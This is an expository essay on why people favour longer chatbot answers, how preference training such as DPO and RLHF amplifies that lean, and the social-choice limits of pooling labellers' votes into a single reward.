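A reader who can't check an answer may judge it by its length. If so, padding should make an answer more appealing, especially to people who have little at stake or know little about the subject.

Psychologists found this pattern long before chatbots. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Students who thought the exam might affect them paid attention to quality. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three did, but nine weak ones persuaded them less. Students who thought the exam was years away found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak.

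An arena visitor trying out a test question is like the students who had nothing at stake. Someone who needs to wear the shirt to dinner has more reason to notice that four of the six suggested methods are the same.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a similar effect with chatbots. Three language models answered multiple-choice or trivia questions, getting between 50% and 63% right. Each model then wrote explanations of its chosen answers. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people saw explanations with three lengths and three degrees of expressed certainty, and estimated how likely the model was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

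This is the clearest evidence that length can mislead, because the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the explanation. Much of the material was also hard for people without specialist knowledge, who could do little but judge how the explanation sounded. But participants rated explanations one at a time, so they never chose between a long one and a short one. Taking length as a sign of knowledge may also be sensible in daily life. If models usually write more when they know more, readers who do this will often be right, though they will go wrong in an experiment that removes the correlation.

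Participants in the PRISM study likewise tended to see longer answers as more factual. Visible effort may also impress people, who rate a poem more highly when told that it took longer to write. In *Worth the Wait?*, voters were 23 percentage points less likely to call the same text complete when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues suggest visible effort as one reason. The other possibility is that text is easier to follow when it appears gradually.

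Some evidence goes the other way. GPT-4 did not favor an answer pasted three times, though a person might spot crude repetition and still prefer an answer with subtler padding. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warmth and personal context in chatbot answers, found that answer length did not predict how persuasive the answers were. But its longer answers had only about 21 more words than its shorter ones, and those words came with the personal context being tested, so the result is very weak evidence about the effect of an extra 240 words.

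### Voting without using the answer

Someone who reads only the 60-word answer about the shirt is unlikely to notice that it doesn't mention wool. The omission is obvious beside an answer that warns about wool, even to a reader who owns none. People with no settled view about length may form one while comparing two answers, when omissions are easy to see. They are less likely to penalize an answer for an unnecessary paragraph, particularly if they skipped it.

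The voter also avoids most of the burden of a long answer. They can skim it, and they never learn whether the stain came out. In the example with the shirt, the tablecloth and the carpet, skimming lowers c for the voter but not for the next person, who has to find the right instructions while cleaning a stain. Sayres and colleagues saw something like this in interviews with 11 people, who tended to scan long answers but said they valued them.

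If seeing two answers side by side affects how people judge them, length should matter more in a comparison than when people judge one answer alone. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on how answers appear on screen, using compar:IA, where visitors can also give an individual answer a thumbs-up. When both answers appeared bit by bit, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for an answer that appeared all at once beside one that was still appearing, but only 1.4 points lower when both appeared all at once. About half of the penalty therefore came from the contrast. An arena could run the same test for length, which would help show how much of the preference for longer answers comes from the side-by-side format.

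### When the preferred answer serves the reader worse

Voters who never face the consequences of an answer may choose one that would serve them badly. Medicine is a good field in which to check this, because experts can rate an answer's danger separately from their preference for it. The clinical study *Preferred, Not Safer* collected 26,804 votes from more than 730 clinicians on answers from 13 models, and the longer answers tended to win. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score meant the answer could mislead or do harm. The paper concludes that preference is a poor guide to safety.

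The votes are more reassuring than that conclusion suggests, because clinicians rarely preferred an answer they considered more dangerous. In the roughly 5,200 comparisons with full scores, the chosen answer scored higher on harmlessness than the rejected one 54% of the time, the same 42% of the time, and lower only 4% of the time. For accuracy, the shares were 61%, 37% and 2%. Clinicians may have adjusted their scores to fit their votes, since the same person gave both, but these figures don't show people choosing length at the expense of safety.

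*Preferred, Not Safer* makes a stronger claim when it compares whole models, reporting that the more popular ones tended to be less safe. But its main table of 12 models shows almost no correlation (about −0.06) between a model's popularity and its rate of harmful answers. The models were also given different cases, and some were given far more heart traces, which nearly all of them read badly. Popularity is still a bad way to choose a medical chatbot if it is unrelated to harm, but that doesn't mean clinicians are drawn to harmful answers.

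The study also does not isolate length. It groups length with clarity and completeness, which a doctor could reasonably want, and finds that the three together predict votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness do. Long answers failed more often, with 50% receiving negative harmlessness scores compared with 23% of short ones. But cases with long descriptions also produced more failures than those with short ones, so difficult cases may account for both the length and the mistakes. The study supports the narrower conclusion that in about a fifth of votes, the winner had no advantage on any of the safety measures, so something else decided the vote.

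In a small experiment reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge whether a chatbot had correctly solved each of 15 reasoning problems. They had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the solutions and left the reasoning before it intact. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short solutions, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

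The experiment's design can't show whether very short and very long answers both make people more likely to agree. The solutions ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were half the length of the long answer about the shirt. Each problem came with a solution of only one length, and the researchers sorted the solutions into three groups afterwards. Each group had only two or three of the seven wrong solutions, so one unusually obvious mistake could produce the whole peak in the medium group. The margins of error also overlap, at 13–42% for short, 36–71% for medium and 17–49% for long. The experiment does give a reason to doubt that longer explanations help people catch errors, a benefit readers might expect from them.

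### Findings that favour brevity

The most dramatic result in favour of short answers is also the least reliable. Esposito (2025), in *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex*, reports that 47% of participants preferred a search product with a 113-word sample answer, while 4% preferred ChatGPT, which gave a 466-word answer to the same question. Esposito founded the company that makes the winning product. The paper gives its sample size as "10,000 (est.)", shows the answers to only one question, "What is ArXiv?", and lists a score of 0.2 on a scale that starts at 1. The five products also differed in layout and in how many sources they cited. The ranking doesn't follow length either, since a 237-word answer came second, ahead of a 195-word one.

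The argument in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* deserves more weight. On simple tasks, the paper cites a 2024 study which found that people preferred simple explanations for simple events and accepted complicated ones when the event required them. It also cites a 2021 study in which users thought better of chatbots that demanded less mental effort and were more inclined to return to them. Neither finding comes from people choosing between a long and a short answer, but together they suggest that people want an answer to match the complexity of the question.

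Hu and colleagues give an example of that kind. Asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model answered briefly and another at length. GPT-4 chose the long answer, while the human judges chose the short one. The researchers picked this single case to make a point, but it fits the information account. When a question needs only a yes or a no, readers can see at once that the rest is surplus, so the account predicts that they will prefer the short answer.

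### Good reasons and bias

Extra content is the best-supported reason for choosing a longer answer, and it is a good reason when the reader could use that content. Choosing an answer because it covers several meanings of a vague question is also reasonable, though less so when the person can simply ask again. Neither is length bias, because in these cases the longer answer is better for the reader.

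Two biases can favor longer answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that length can make people more confident in an answer that is no more likely to be right. Voters can also underestimate the effort of reading a long answer, because they skim it and then leave. This second bias is easy to overlook, since every sentence in the longer answer may be true and relevant to somebody. The first bias has direct experimental support, while the case for the second rests mostly on reasoning and a few interviews.

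The size of each share can't be worked out from these studies, but they do support a guess about the trial of four shirt answers, which no arena has yet run. The version with two more methods would probably beat the original 60-word answer. The version padded with restatements would probably lose to the original among people who read both, and might win among people who don't. The result for the version with a passage on wine pigments is the hardest to predict, because the passage adds real information that won't help clean the shirt but may well interest a voter who isn't going to clean one.

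## How training turns a modest lean towards length into long answers

Training can exaggerate people's preference for longer answers, whatever their reasons for it. Even if only 60% of votes favoured the longer answer, a model can learn to write it nearly every time, because the training objective rewards high scores rather than matching the split in votes.

### From 60% of votes to 98% of answers

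Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one long and one short, which are equally good in every other way, and the reference model writes each half the time. As before, a 60% vote for the longer answer means a score gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Putting that gap into the formula for the best policy gives:

odds of the longer answer = e^(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

When β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the policy writes the longer answer 60% of the time, just as people voted. When β is 0.5, the odds are 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. When β is 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, or 98%. The same calculation for other leans gives these shares of long answers:

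| Votes for the longer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 56% | 56% | 62% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The 52% and 56% rows correspond to the advantages that the French team and LMSYS estimated for one standard step of extra length.

When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is too small to prevent this. Going from 50% long answers to 98% raises the average score by about 0.20 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.61. The penalty would be three times the gain with β at 1, but with β at 0.1 it is 0.06, less than a third of the gain.

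The result also depends on how often the reference model writes the longer answer. If it did so only once in 100 times, a β of 0.1 would bring that to 37%, not 98%. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant.

All this assumes only two answers, scores that match the votes exactly, and training that reaches the best possible policy. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran an experiment close to this ideal case. They added signatures to existing answers and simulated 60 labellers with known leanings towards certain first names. When two answers differed only in whether the name was a woman's or a man's, the simulated labellers chose the woman's name about 72% of the time. The reference model used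 women's and men's names equally often. After DPO with β at 0.1, a small model gave women's names a probability of 96%. The formula overstated the effect, predicting more than 99.9%, but the model's lean was still much stronger than the labellers'.

Length grew less when Ferrara and colleagues trained on MultiPref, a public set of comparisons by 227 real labellers. When two answers clearly differed in length, the longer one won 73% of the votes. DPO with the same β lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and a larger model's from 310 to 378. Any reader would notice increases of 33% and 22%, but they are far smaller than the bottom row of the table would suggest. This is probably because a signature is one choice, while the length of an answer depends on hundreds of small ones, and training stopped after 1,000 steps.

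Answers with Markdown formatting won by almost the same margin on MultiPref, but DPO changed the models' use of Markdown too little to distinguish from chance. Although the arithmetic explains how a modest lean can become a strong habit, it doesn't predict which leans training will amplify.

### How much of the early gains came from length

The reward model can exaggerate a lean towards length before the policy is trained. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and machine-made pairs of conversational replies. The longer answer won 56%, 60% and 63% of these comparisons respectively. The slight lean in WebGPT produced a reward model whose scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length across different answers to the same prompt.

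The researchers followed individual comparisons through training to find out why. The reward models stayed nearly undecided about most of them. They were confident mainly where the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked a longer answer that had lost. Length is much easier than quality to learn from noisy votes.

Reinforcement learning then raised the average length of answers on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues compared scores before and after training among answers whose lengths fell within the same 20-token band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the improvement in score remained, compared with 27% for the conversational replies and 53% for Stack Exchange, where the starting model's answers were already near the length limit.

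They also threw out the reward model and trained on length alone. Their replacement was 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest when an answer hits a target length. Here is how often each version beat the starting model:

| What the developer optimised | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, with no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

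The judges were simulated with AI models, which may be biased towards longer answers. But that bias can't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT and the conversational replies, the longest of eight answers sampled before training on length was longer on average than the trained model's answers, but did worse. The training evidently improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by describing things more fully. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on the conversational replies fell from 64% to 51%.

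This work found that optimizing for reward models of that period, trained on these data, improved answers about as much as optimizing for a target length did. It does not prove that RLHF merely taught models to pad, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their data, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words to the shorter version's 171. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct one was short or wordy.

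All five failed this test. An older model, built on a 2021 design called DeBERTa, chose the correct solution more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones, including some of the highest-ranked, chose it less often, so adding words to a right answer could make them score a wrong one higher. One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave modestly higher scores to longer answers on a broader benchmark, though some of those answers may have been better.

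The relation between length and reward is also nonlinear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a second, small model to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. This resembles the diminishing returns in the French arena votes, and it means that beyond some point the policy gets little or no extra reward for longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found in early experiments that some combinations of model and data produced no runaway lengthening.

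### Ways of correcting for length

The simplest correction is to balance the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. When Singhal and colleagues did this with the Stack Exchange data, the trained model's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and the simulated judges preferred them to the uncorrected model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted only 53% of choices, when guessing would get 50%.

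In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) write new comparisons instead of discarding old ones. They pad or trim an answer while keeping its meaning, and check whether the reward model's preference changes. If it changes in more than half of these checks, they treat the original preference as biased and train on the reversed one. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content. They report less length bias and more concise answers. The method depends on the edits removing nothing that a reader would miss. A classifier checks for this but can't guarantee it.

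A developer can also penalise length by subtracting a little from the score for every token. In Singhal and colleagues' conversational setting, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred these answers to the unpenalised model's only 44% of the time. In the other two settings, the score didn't rise during training, so the policy failed to learn.

A subtler approach separates length from the rest of the score. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to correlate with length and the other not to, and uses only the second to train the policy. Zhao and colleagues replaced ODIN's linear relation between length and reward with their fitted curve. They used the corrected reward model to relabel a set of comparisons, then trained on those labels with DPO. One model's answers averaged 174 tokens with these labels, compared with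 254 with labels from an uncorrected reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate over the starting model was 62.2% instead of 58.6%.

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to judge separately whether an answer meets a length requirement stated in the request and whether people like its content. They report less length bias and better obedience to length instructions, which fine-tuned models had often ignored. This is an attractive solution when the user gives a length, but the person with the wine stain didn't give one.

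### When a correction makes answers worse

Bu and colleagues object that these methods treat length the same way for every question, although some questions need long answers. On WebGPT, their uncorrected reward model predicted 62.2% of labellers' choices. Balancing removed the correlation between score and length but lowered accuracy to 59.1%, and ODIN lowered accuracy to 57.9%. They then trained a reward model that adjusts how much length counts according to the prompt. It predicted 63.2% of choices, with almost no overall correlation between score and length.

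Their more detailed evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that balancing raised the error rate on "length-sensitive" questions from 19% to 44%, but they identified those questions by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. A reward model that relies less on length will almost certainly make more mistakes on comparisons that the longer answer won, whether or not the question called for a long answer.

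Zhao and colleagues consider the same kind of loss a success. In their test data, the longer answer won 58% of comparisons, so a reward model can raise its accuracy just by favouring length. Their correction lowered accuracy from 81% to 74% where the longer answer had won, and raised it from 57% to 66% where the shorter one had won. On this view, the lost accuracy came from a shortcut that the reward model should never have used. Accuracy can't settle the disagreement, because it measures how well the reward model matches users' votes, and the dispute is over what those votes mean.

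The behaviour of the trained policies is better evidence for Bu and colleagues. Answers averaged 261 tokens with the uncorrected reward model, and balancing cut them to 125. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the uncorrected model's answers to the balanced model's by 45% to 25%, with the rest ties. The prompt-dependent version averaged 228 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the uncorrected model's by 37% to 28%. A bias towards length in the judge may explain the first result, but it can't easily explain the second, where the preferred answers were shorter on average.

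Lamparth and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model prevented from earning reward through length may earn it through some other bias. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning and a penalty on length. As they increased the penalty, answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open general-knowledge questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop in accuracy.

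Pressure to shorten answers is likely to make them sound more confident, because hedging takes words and reward models already tend to score it lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, though, because it added a length penalty to Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues found had already overcorrected for length. A milder correction to a reward model that favoured length might do less damage.

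The warning about testing is better supported. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof constructs four starting models. The same corrected reward model gets identical test results in all four cases, but training with it produces different outcomes. The remedy is to examine what the model writes after training with the corrected reward, and to measure confidence and flattery as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a bias had gone rather than moved.

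### A bias parameter for each labeller

Ferrara and colleagues' own method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), puts the suspected bias into the model of how people vote. The developer declares a feature, such as length, and gives each labeller a number for how strongly they favour it. The chance that labeller k prefers A to B becomes:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + θ_k × (long_A − long_B))

Here θ_k is the labeller's bias, and "long" is 1 if an answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and 0 otherwise. As in ordinary DPO, the scores come from the policy's own probabilities. Training fits the policy and the biases together, and the developer then keeps only the policy.

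If someone with a large length bias θ picks the long answer, the bias explains part of that choice, so the policy learns less from it. It learns more when the same person picks the short answer, because that choice goes against their bias. When the two answers are similar in length, the bias term disappears and the method is ordinary DPO.

MultiPref suits this method because it records who cast each vote. It contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts, and after dropping ties Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 votes. These are the average lengths of the answers, in tokens:

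| Model | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO, a bias for each labeller | BA-DPO, one shared bias | DPO with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 289 | 385 | 335 | 341 | 311 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 310 | 378 | 347 | 344 | 317 |

BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the length that DPO had added, and about half in a check on a third model, Mistral-7B. The penalty removed more, even at a quarter of its published strength. At full strength, it cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens but made them heavier in Markdown than DPO's, again replacing one bias with another.

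Because a longer answer is sometimes better, Ferrara and colleagues judged each policy by how well it predicted votes kept out of training, rather than by how few tokens it used. After DPO, the small model was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs of unequal length than on pairs of similar length, a sign that it had learned to favour length. BA-DPO reduced that gap to 2 points or less. The penalty made the gap negative, because the model had begun to favour short answers.

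However, in an earlier set of runs, the small DPO model predicted 64% of votes between answers of unequal length but only 52% of votes between answers of similar length. BA-DPO brought the 64% down to about 52%, so without length as a cue, the model predicted its labellers' preferences barely better than chance.

The table also shows that the individual biases contributed nothing to the correction, since one shared number did just as well. Even the version with a bias for each labeller learns a shared average plus each person's deviation from it. When Ferrara and colleagues removed the shared average and let all 227 numbers vary freely, the method undid only 17% of the lengthening. It undid 16% when they assigned the votes to labellers at random.

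The policy has no information about who will read its answer, so it can learn only the part of the bias that labellers share. The shared average captures that part quickly because every vote between answers of unequal length updates it, whereas each labeller's individual number changes only when that labeller votes. The individual numbers are still useful for describing people, and with the simulated labellers their correlations with the true biases were 0.95 and 0.98.

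### What the votes leave open

BA-DPO can measure differences between labellers, but votes can't reveal how biased they are as a group. Imagine two labellers who compare long and short answers that are otherwise alike. One picks the long answer 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.85, and the other picks it 50% of the time, a log-odds of 0. In the model, each labeller's log-odds is the value of the extra length plus that person's bias. All three rows below therefore predict exactly the same votes:

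| Value of the extra length | First labeller's bias | Second labeller's bias | Long answers from the policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.42 | 99% |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | over 99.9% |

If extra length has no value, the first labeller is biased towards it and the second judges correctly. If it is worth 0.85, the first judges correctly and the second is biased towards brevity. The gap between the two labellers is 0.85 in every row, so we can infer it from their votes. But we can't tell from the votes which row is right, even though the rows lead to very different policies.

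Ferrara and colleagues prove this in general. Adding any constant to the value of length and subtracting it from every labeller's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Collecting more votes or adding labellers therefore doesn't help distinguish between length being valuable and every labeller being equally biased towards it.

BA-DPO still produces a single policy because training starts from the reference model with the biases at zero. The shared bias then absorbs most of the common lean before the policy can. In effect, the method treats whatever labellers share beyond the reference model's habits as bias. A developer can instead set a target, such as an even split between women's and men's names in signatures, which is easy to defend. Ferrara and colleagues say that length has no such fair value and that the reference model is the only sensible anchor for it, while calling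 the choice of anchor "a normative decision".

Even their reference models weren't neutral about length. The models had learned to imitate the answer that most labellers chose in each comparison, and when the answers clearly differed in length, that was usually the longer one. The 289-token baseline for measuring DPO's lengthening therefore probably reflects some of the same preference for length.

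Other evidence could narrow the range. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a few votes from people known to be unbiased, but someone would first have to define how an unbiased person judges a 300-word answer. A randomised trial could show how often people vote for pure padding, and a follow-up could show whether the advice removed the stain. Neither would measure how much reading about a second method is worth to someone who needed only one. A developer decides that by choosing a penalty, a target or a reference model. Applying ordinary DPO is also a decision, because it treats the labellers' entire shared lean as value.

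## What is lost when many people's choices are pooled into one score

Reward models and DPO both learn a single ordering of answers from all the labellers' choices, without recording who made which choice. When labellers disagree, this pooled preference may not match what any of them wants.

If the 300-word answer about the shirt gets 60% of the votes, each voter might lean mildly towards it and pick it six times in ten. Or there might be two camps, with 60 voters in 100 who always pick it and 40 who never do. Or 20 might always pick it while the other 80 choose at random. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.405 in all three cases, and under the earlier assumptions a policy trained with β at 0.1 writes the long answer 98% of the time. That suits everyone slightly if they all lean mildly towards it, but if there are two camps, 40 people in 100 nearly always get the answer they firmly reject.

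Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same vote shares once the labellers' identities are removed. Collecting more votes of the same kind therefore can't show which mixture produced them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled score as the taste of a "mythical user", the one imaginary person whose preferences best explain everyone's votes.

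Pooling makes sense when labellers are all judging the same fact, such as whether peroxide bleaches cotton, because their errors tend to cancel out. It is harder to defend when one reader wants an explanation and another wants a quick answer.

### Strength of preference

In the earlier example of the shirt, the tablecloth and the carpet, everyone always voted for the answer that suited them better, so the votes didn't show how much anyone cared. The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that people waver when two answers are worth nearly the same to them, so how consistently they vote is a clue to how strongly they prefer one answer.

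Suppose 60 of 100 people gain something from the long answer and 40 lose twice as much. If we measure benefit in the formula's units, someone who gains 2 picks the long answer with probability σ(2), or 88.1%.

| Gain for 60 people | Loss for 40 people | Gainers who pick long | Losers who pick long | Votes for long | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 48.6% | −0.2 |
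| 2 | 4 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 53.6% | −0.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 98.2% | under 0.1% | 58.9% | −0.8 |

In the first row, the long answer narrowly loses, as it should if the aim is to benefit people on average. In the second row, the stakes are twice as high and the long answer wins, even though it does more harm than in the first. In the third row, it does even more harm and wins by a larger margin.

This happens because σ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. When the gain rises from 1 to 2, the gainers become 15 percentage points more likely to pick the long answer. The losers were already voting against it 88% of the time, close to the 100% limit, so doubling their loss raises that share by only about 10 points, and there are fewer of them. Near the middle, where σ is almost straight, vote shares follow average benefit closely.

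Training then magnifies the error. With β at 0.1 and the same even start as before, a 53.6% vote for long answers leads the model to give them 81% of the time. If training had used the average benefit of −0.4 instead, the model would give long answers 2% of the time.

Even the first row depends on the assumption that people waver because they care little. A labeller may also waver because they are distracted, and would look the same in the data as someone with no strong view.

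*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a higher-stakes example, in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most of the customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users get a slightly shorter answer as a result, but a few may not hear about money they need to afford college.

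Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using only comparisons, even with unlimited votes. Pooling does recover that ranking in the special case where each person's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. Preferences about length are unlikely to meet that condition, because someone who dislikes a 300-word answer will probably dislike a 500-word one too.

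### The answers on offer help to decide the winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that pooling amounts to a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. Bradley–Terry scores give the same ranking when there are unlimited votes, pairs are sampled evenly and every answer has its own score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. When the loss is at its minimum, the scores must predict each answer's actual average win rate, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the two rankings must agree.

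Suppose 51 people rank a short answer first, a long one second and a very long one last. Another 49 rank the long answer first, the very long one second and the short one last. Everyone votes according to their ranking.

| Answer | Against short | Against long | Against very long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Long | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| Very long | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

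A majority prefers the short answer to each of the other two, but the long answer gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that the long answer would beat the short one about 67% of the time, but it actually loses 49 to 51. No three scores can reproduce all three pairwise results, so the fitted scores only approximate them.

This may be a good outcome, because nobody ranks the long answer last, while 49 people rank the short one last. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, the average benefits are exactly the Borda scores, 0.745 for the long answer and 0.51 for the short one. But the 51 people could cast the same votes even if they found the long answer as useless as the very long one. The long answer's average benefit would then be only 0.49, and the short answer would be better.

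The influence of the very long answer, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without it, the short answer wins 51 to 49. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random, with short and long equally common, the long answer gets the higher score once the very long one makes up more than 2% of the draws. A developer could therefore change the usual length of the policy's answers by changing which answers labellers see, even if no labeller changes their mind.

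Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same sensitivity in DPO. In one of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two. Another of their examples is about length. Three equally common types of reader value summaries as follows:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
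|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, because against each alternative, two of the three types prefer it. It wins only 50.3% of votes in each comparison, so with β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would write medium summaries about 36% of the time. Training on the average values would reduce that to 2%. The medium length keeps its larger share under DPO because DPO does not account for how strongly two-thirds of readers want to avoid it.

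The pooled order of two options unavoidably depends to some extent on the other options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. One condition is that the pooled order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) takes the usual view that this condition should be relaxed.

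The problem is worse for chatbot answers than for election candidates, because a model can write the same answer in countless ways. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note that a sample may contain many near-copies that differ only in wording or verbosity, and that adding more of them can change the scores of other answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. This requires a measure of similarity, so the developer has to decide whether the same advice in 60 words and in 300 counts as one answer or two.

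Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the 51 people who want the short answer falsely ranked the very long answer above the long one, the long answer's average would fall from 74.5% to 49% and the short answer would win. Paid labellers rarely know enough about the other votes to try this, but an organised group of users might.

Many developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues, pooling then follows a different rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many of these pairwise contests they win. In the example with 51 and 49 people, the short answer would come first. But the developer would also lose the vote shares, and could no longer tell a 51–49 split from a unanimous vote.

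### How much average benefit can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues measured the possible loss with a quantity called distortion. It is the highest average benefit any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the policy a method trains, for the population where this ratio is largest. With a distortion of 2, users could get half the average benefit that the best allowed policy would have given them.

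Their analysis covers one prompt with a fixed list of answers, each worth between 0 and 1 to each user. Votes are unlimited in number, and every user votes by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own:

P(user picks A over B) = σ(s × (user's benefit from A − user's benefit from B))

The number s, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. When one answer is worth 1 and the other 0, they pick the better one 73% of the time if s is 1 and 99.3% if s is 5.

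If each user votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than this:

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

That is 1.08 when s is 1, 2.53 when s is 5 and 5.00 when s is 10. More reliable voters make the problem worse because of the same flattening of σ as before. If someone always picks the better answer, their choices don't show how much better it is.

Suppose s is 5 and the population is like the one in their proof. A long answer is worth 1 to 20% of users, who get nothing from any other answer. The other 80% get nothing from the long answer and 0.1 from any other. Each answer then wins almost exactly half its votes against every other. The long answer has an average benefit of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but the developer sees only ties and, with many answers on the list, could find the best one only by luck.

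RLHF and DPO can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, their distortion is at least about s when s is large, roughly double the minimum, and at most the square of the formula above (6.4 when s is 5). With such a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially with s. In the example Gölz and colleagues constructed, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never writes. The scores fit the votes on that answer well but are inaccurate for the only two answers available to the policy. It is an open question whether distortion can grow this fast when the comparisons come from the reference model.

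A method called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the minimum. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a vote, without using scores. In the example with 51 and 49 people, and no limit on how far the policy can move, it would always write the short answer, because that answer beats each of the other two in a vote. If second choices are worth 0.5, the average benefit is 0.51, compared with 0.745 for the long answer chosen by Borda count, so a method with a better worst-case guarantee can still do worse in a particular case.

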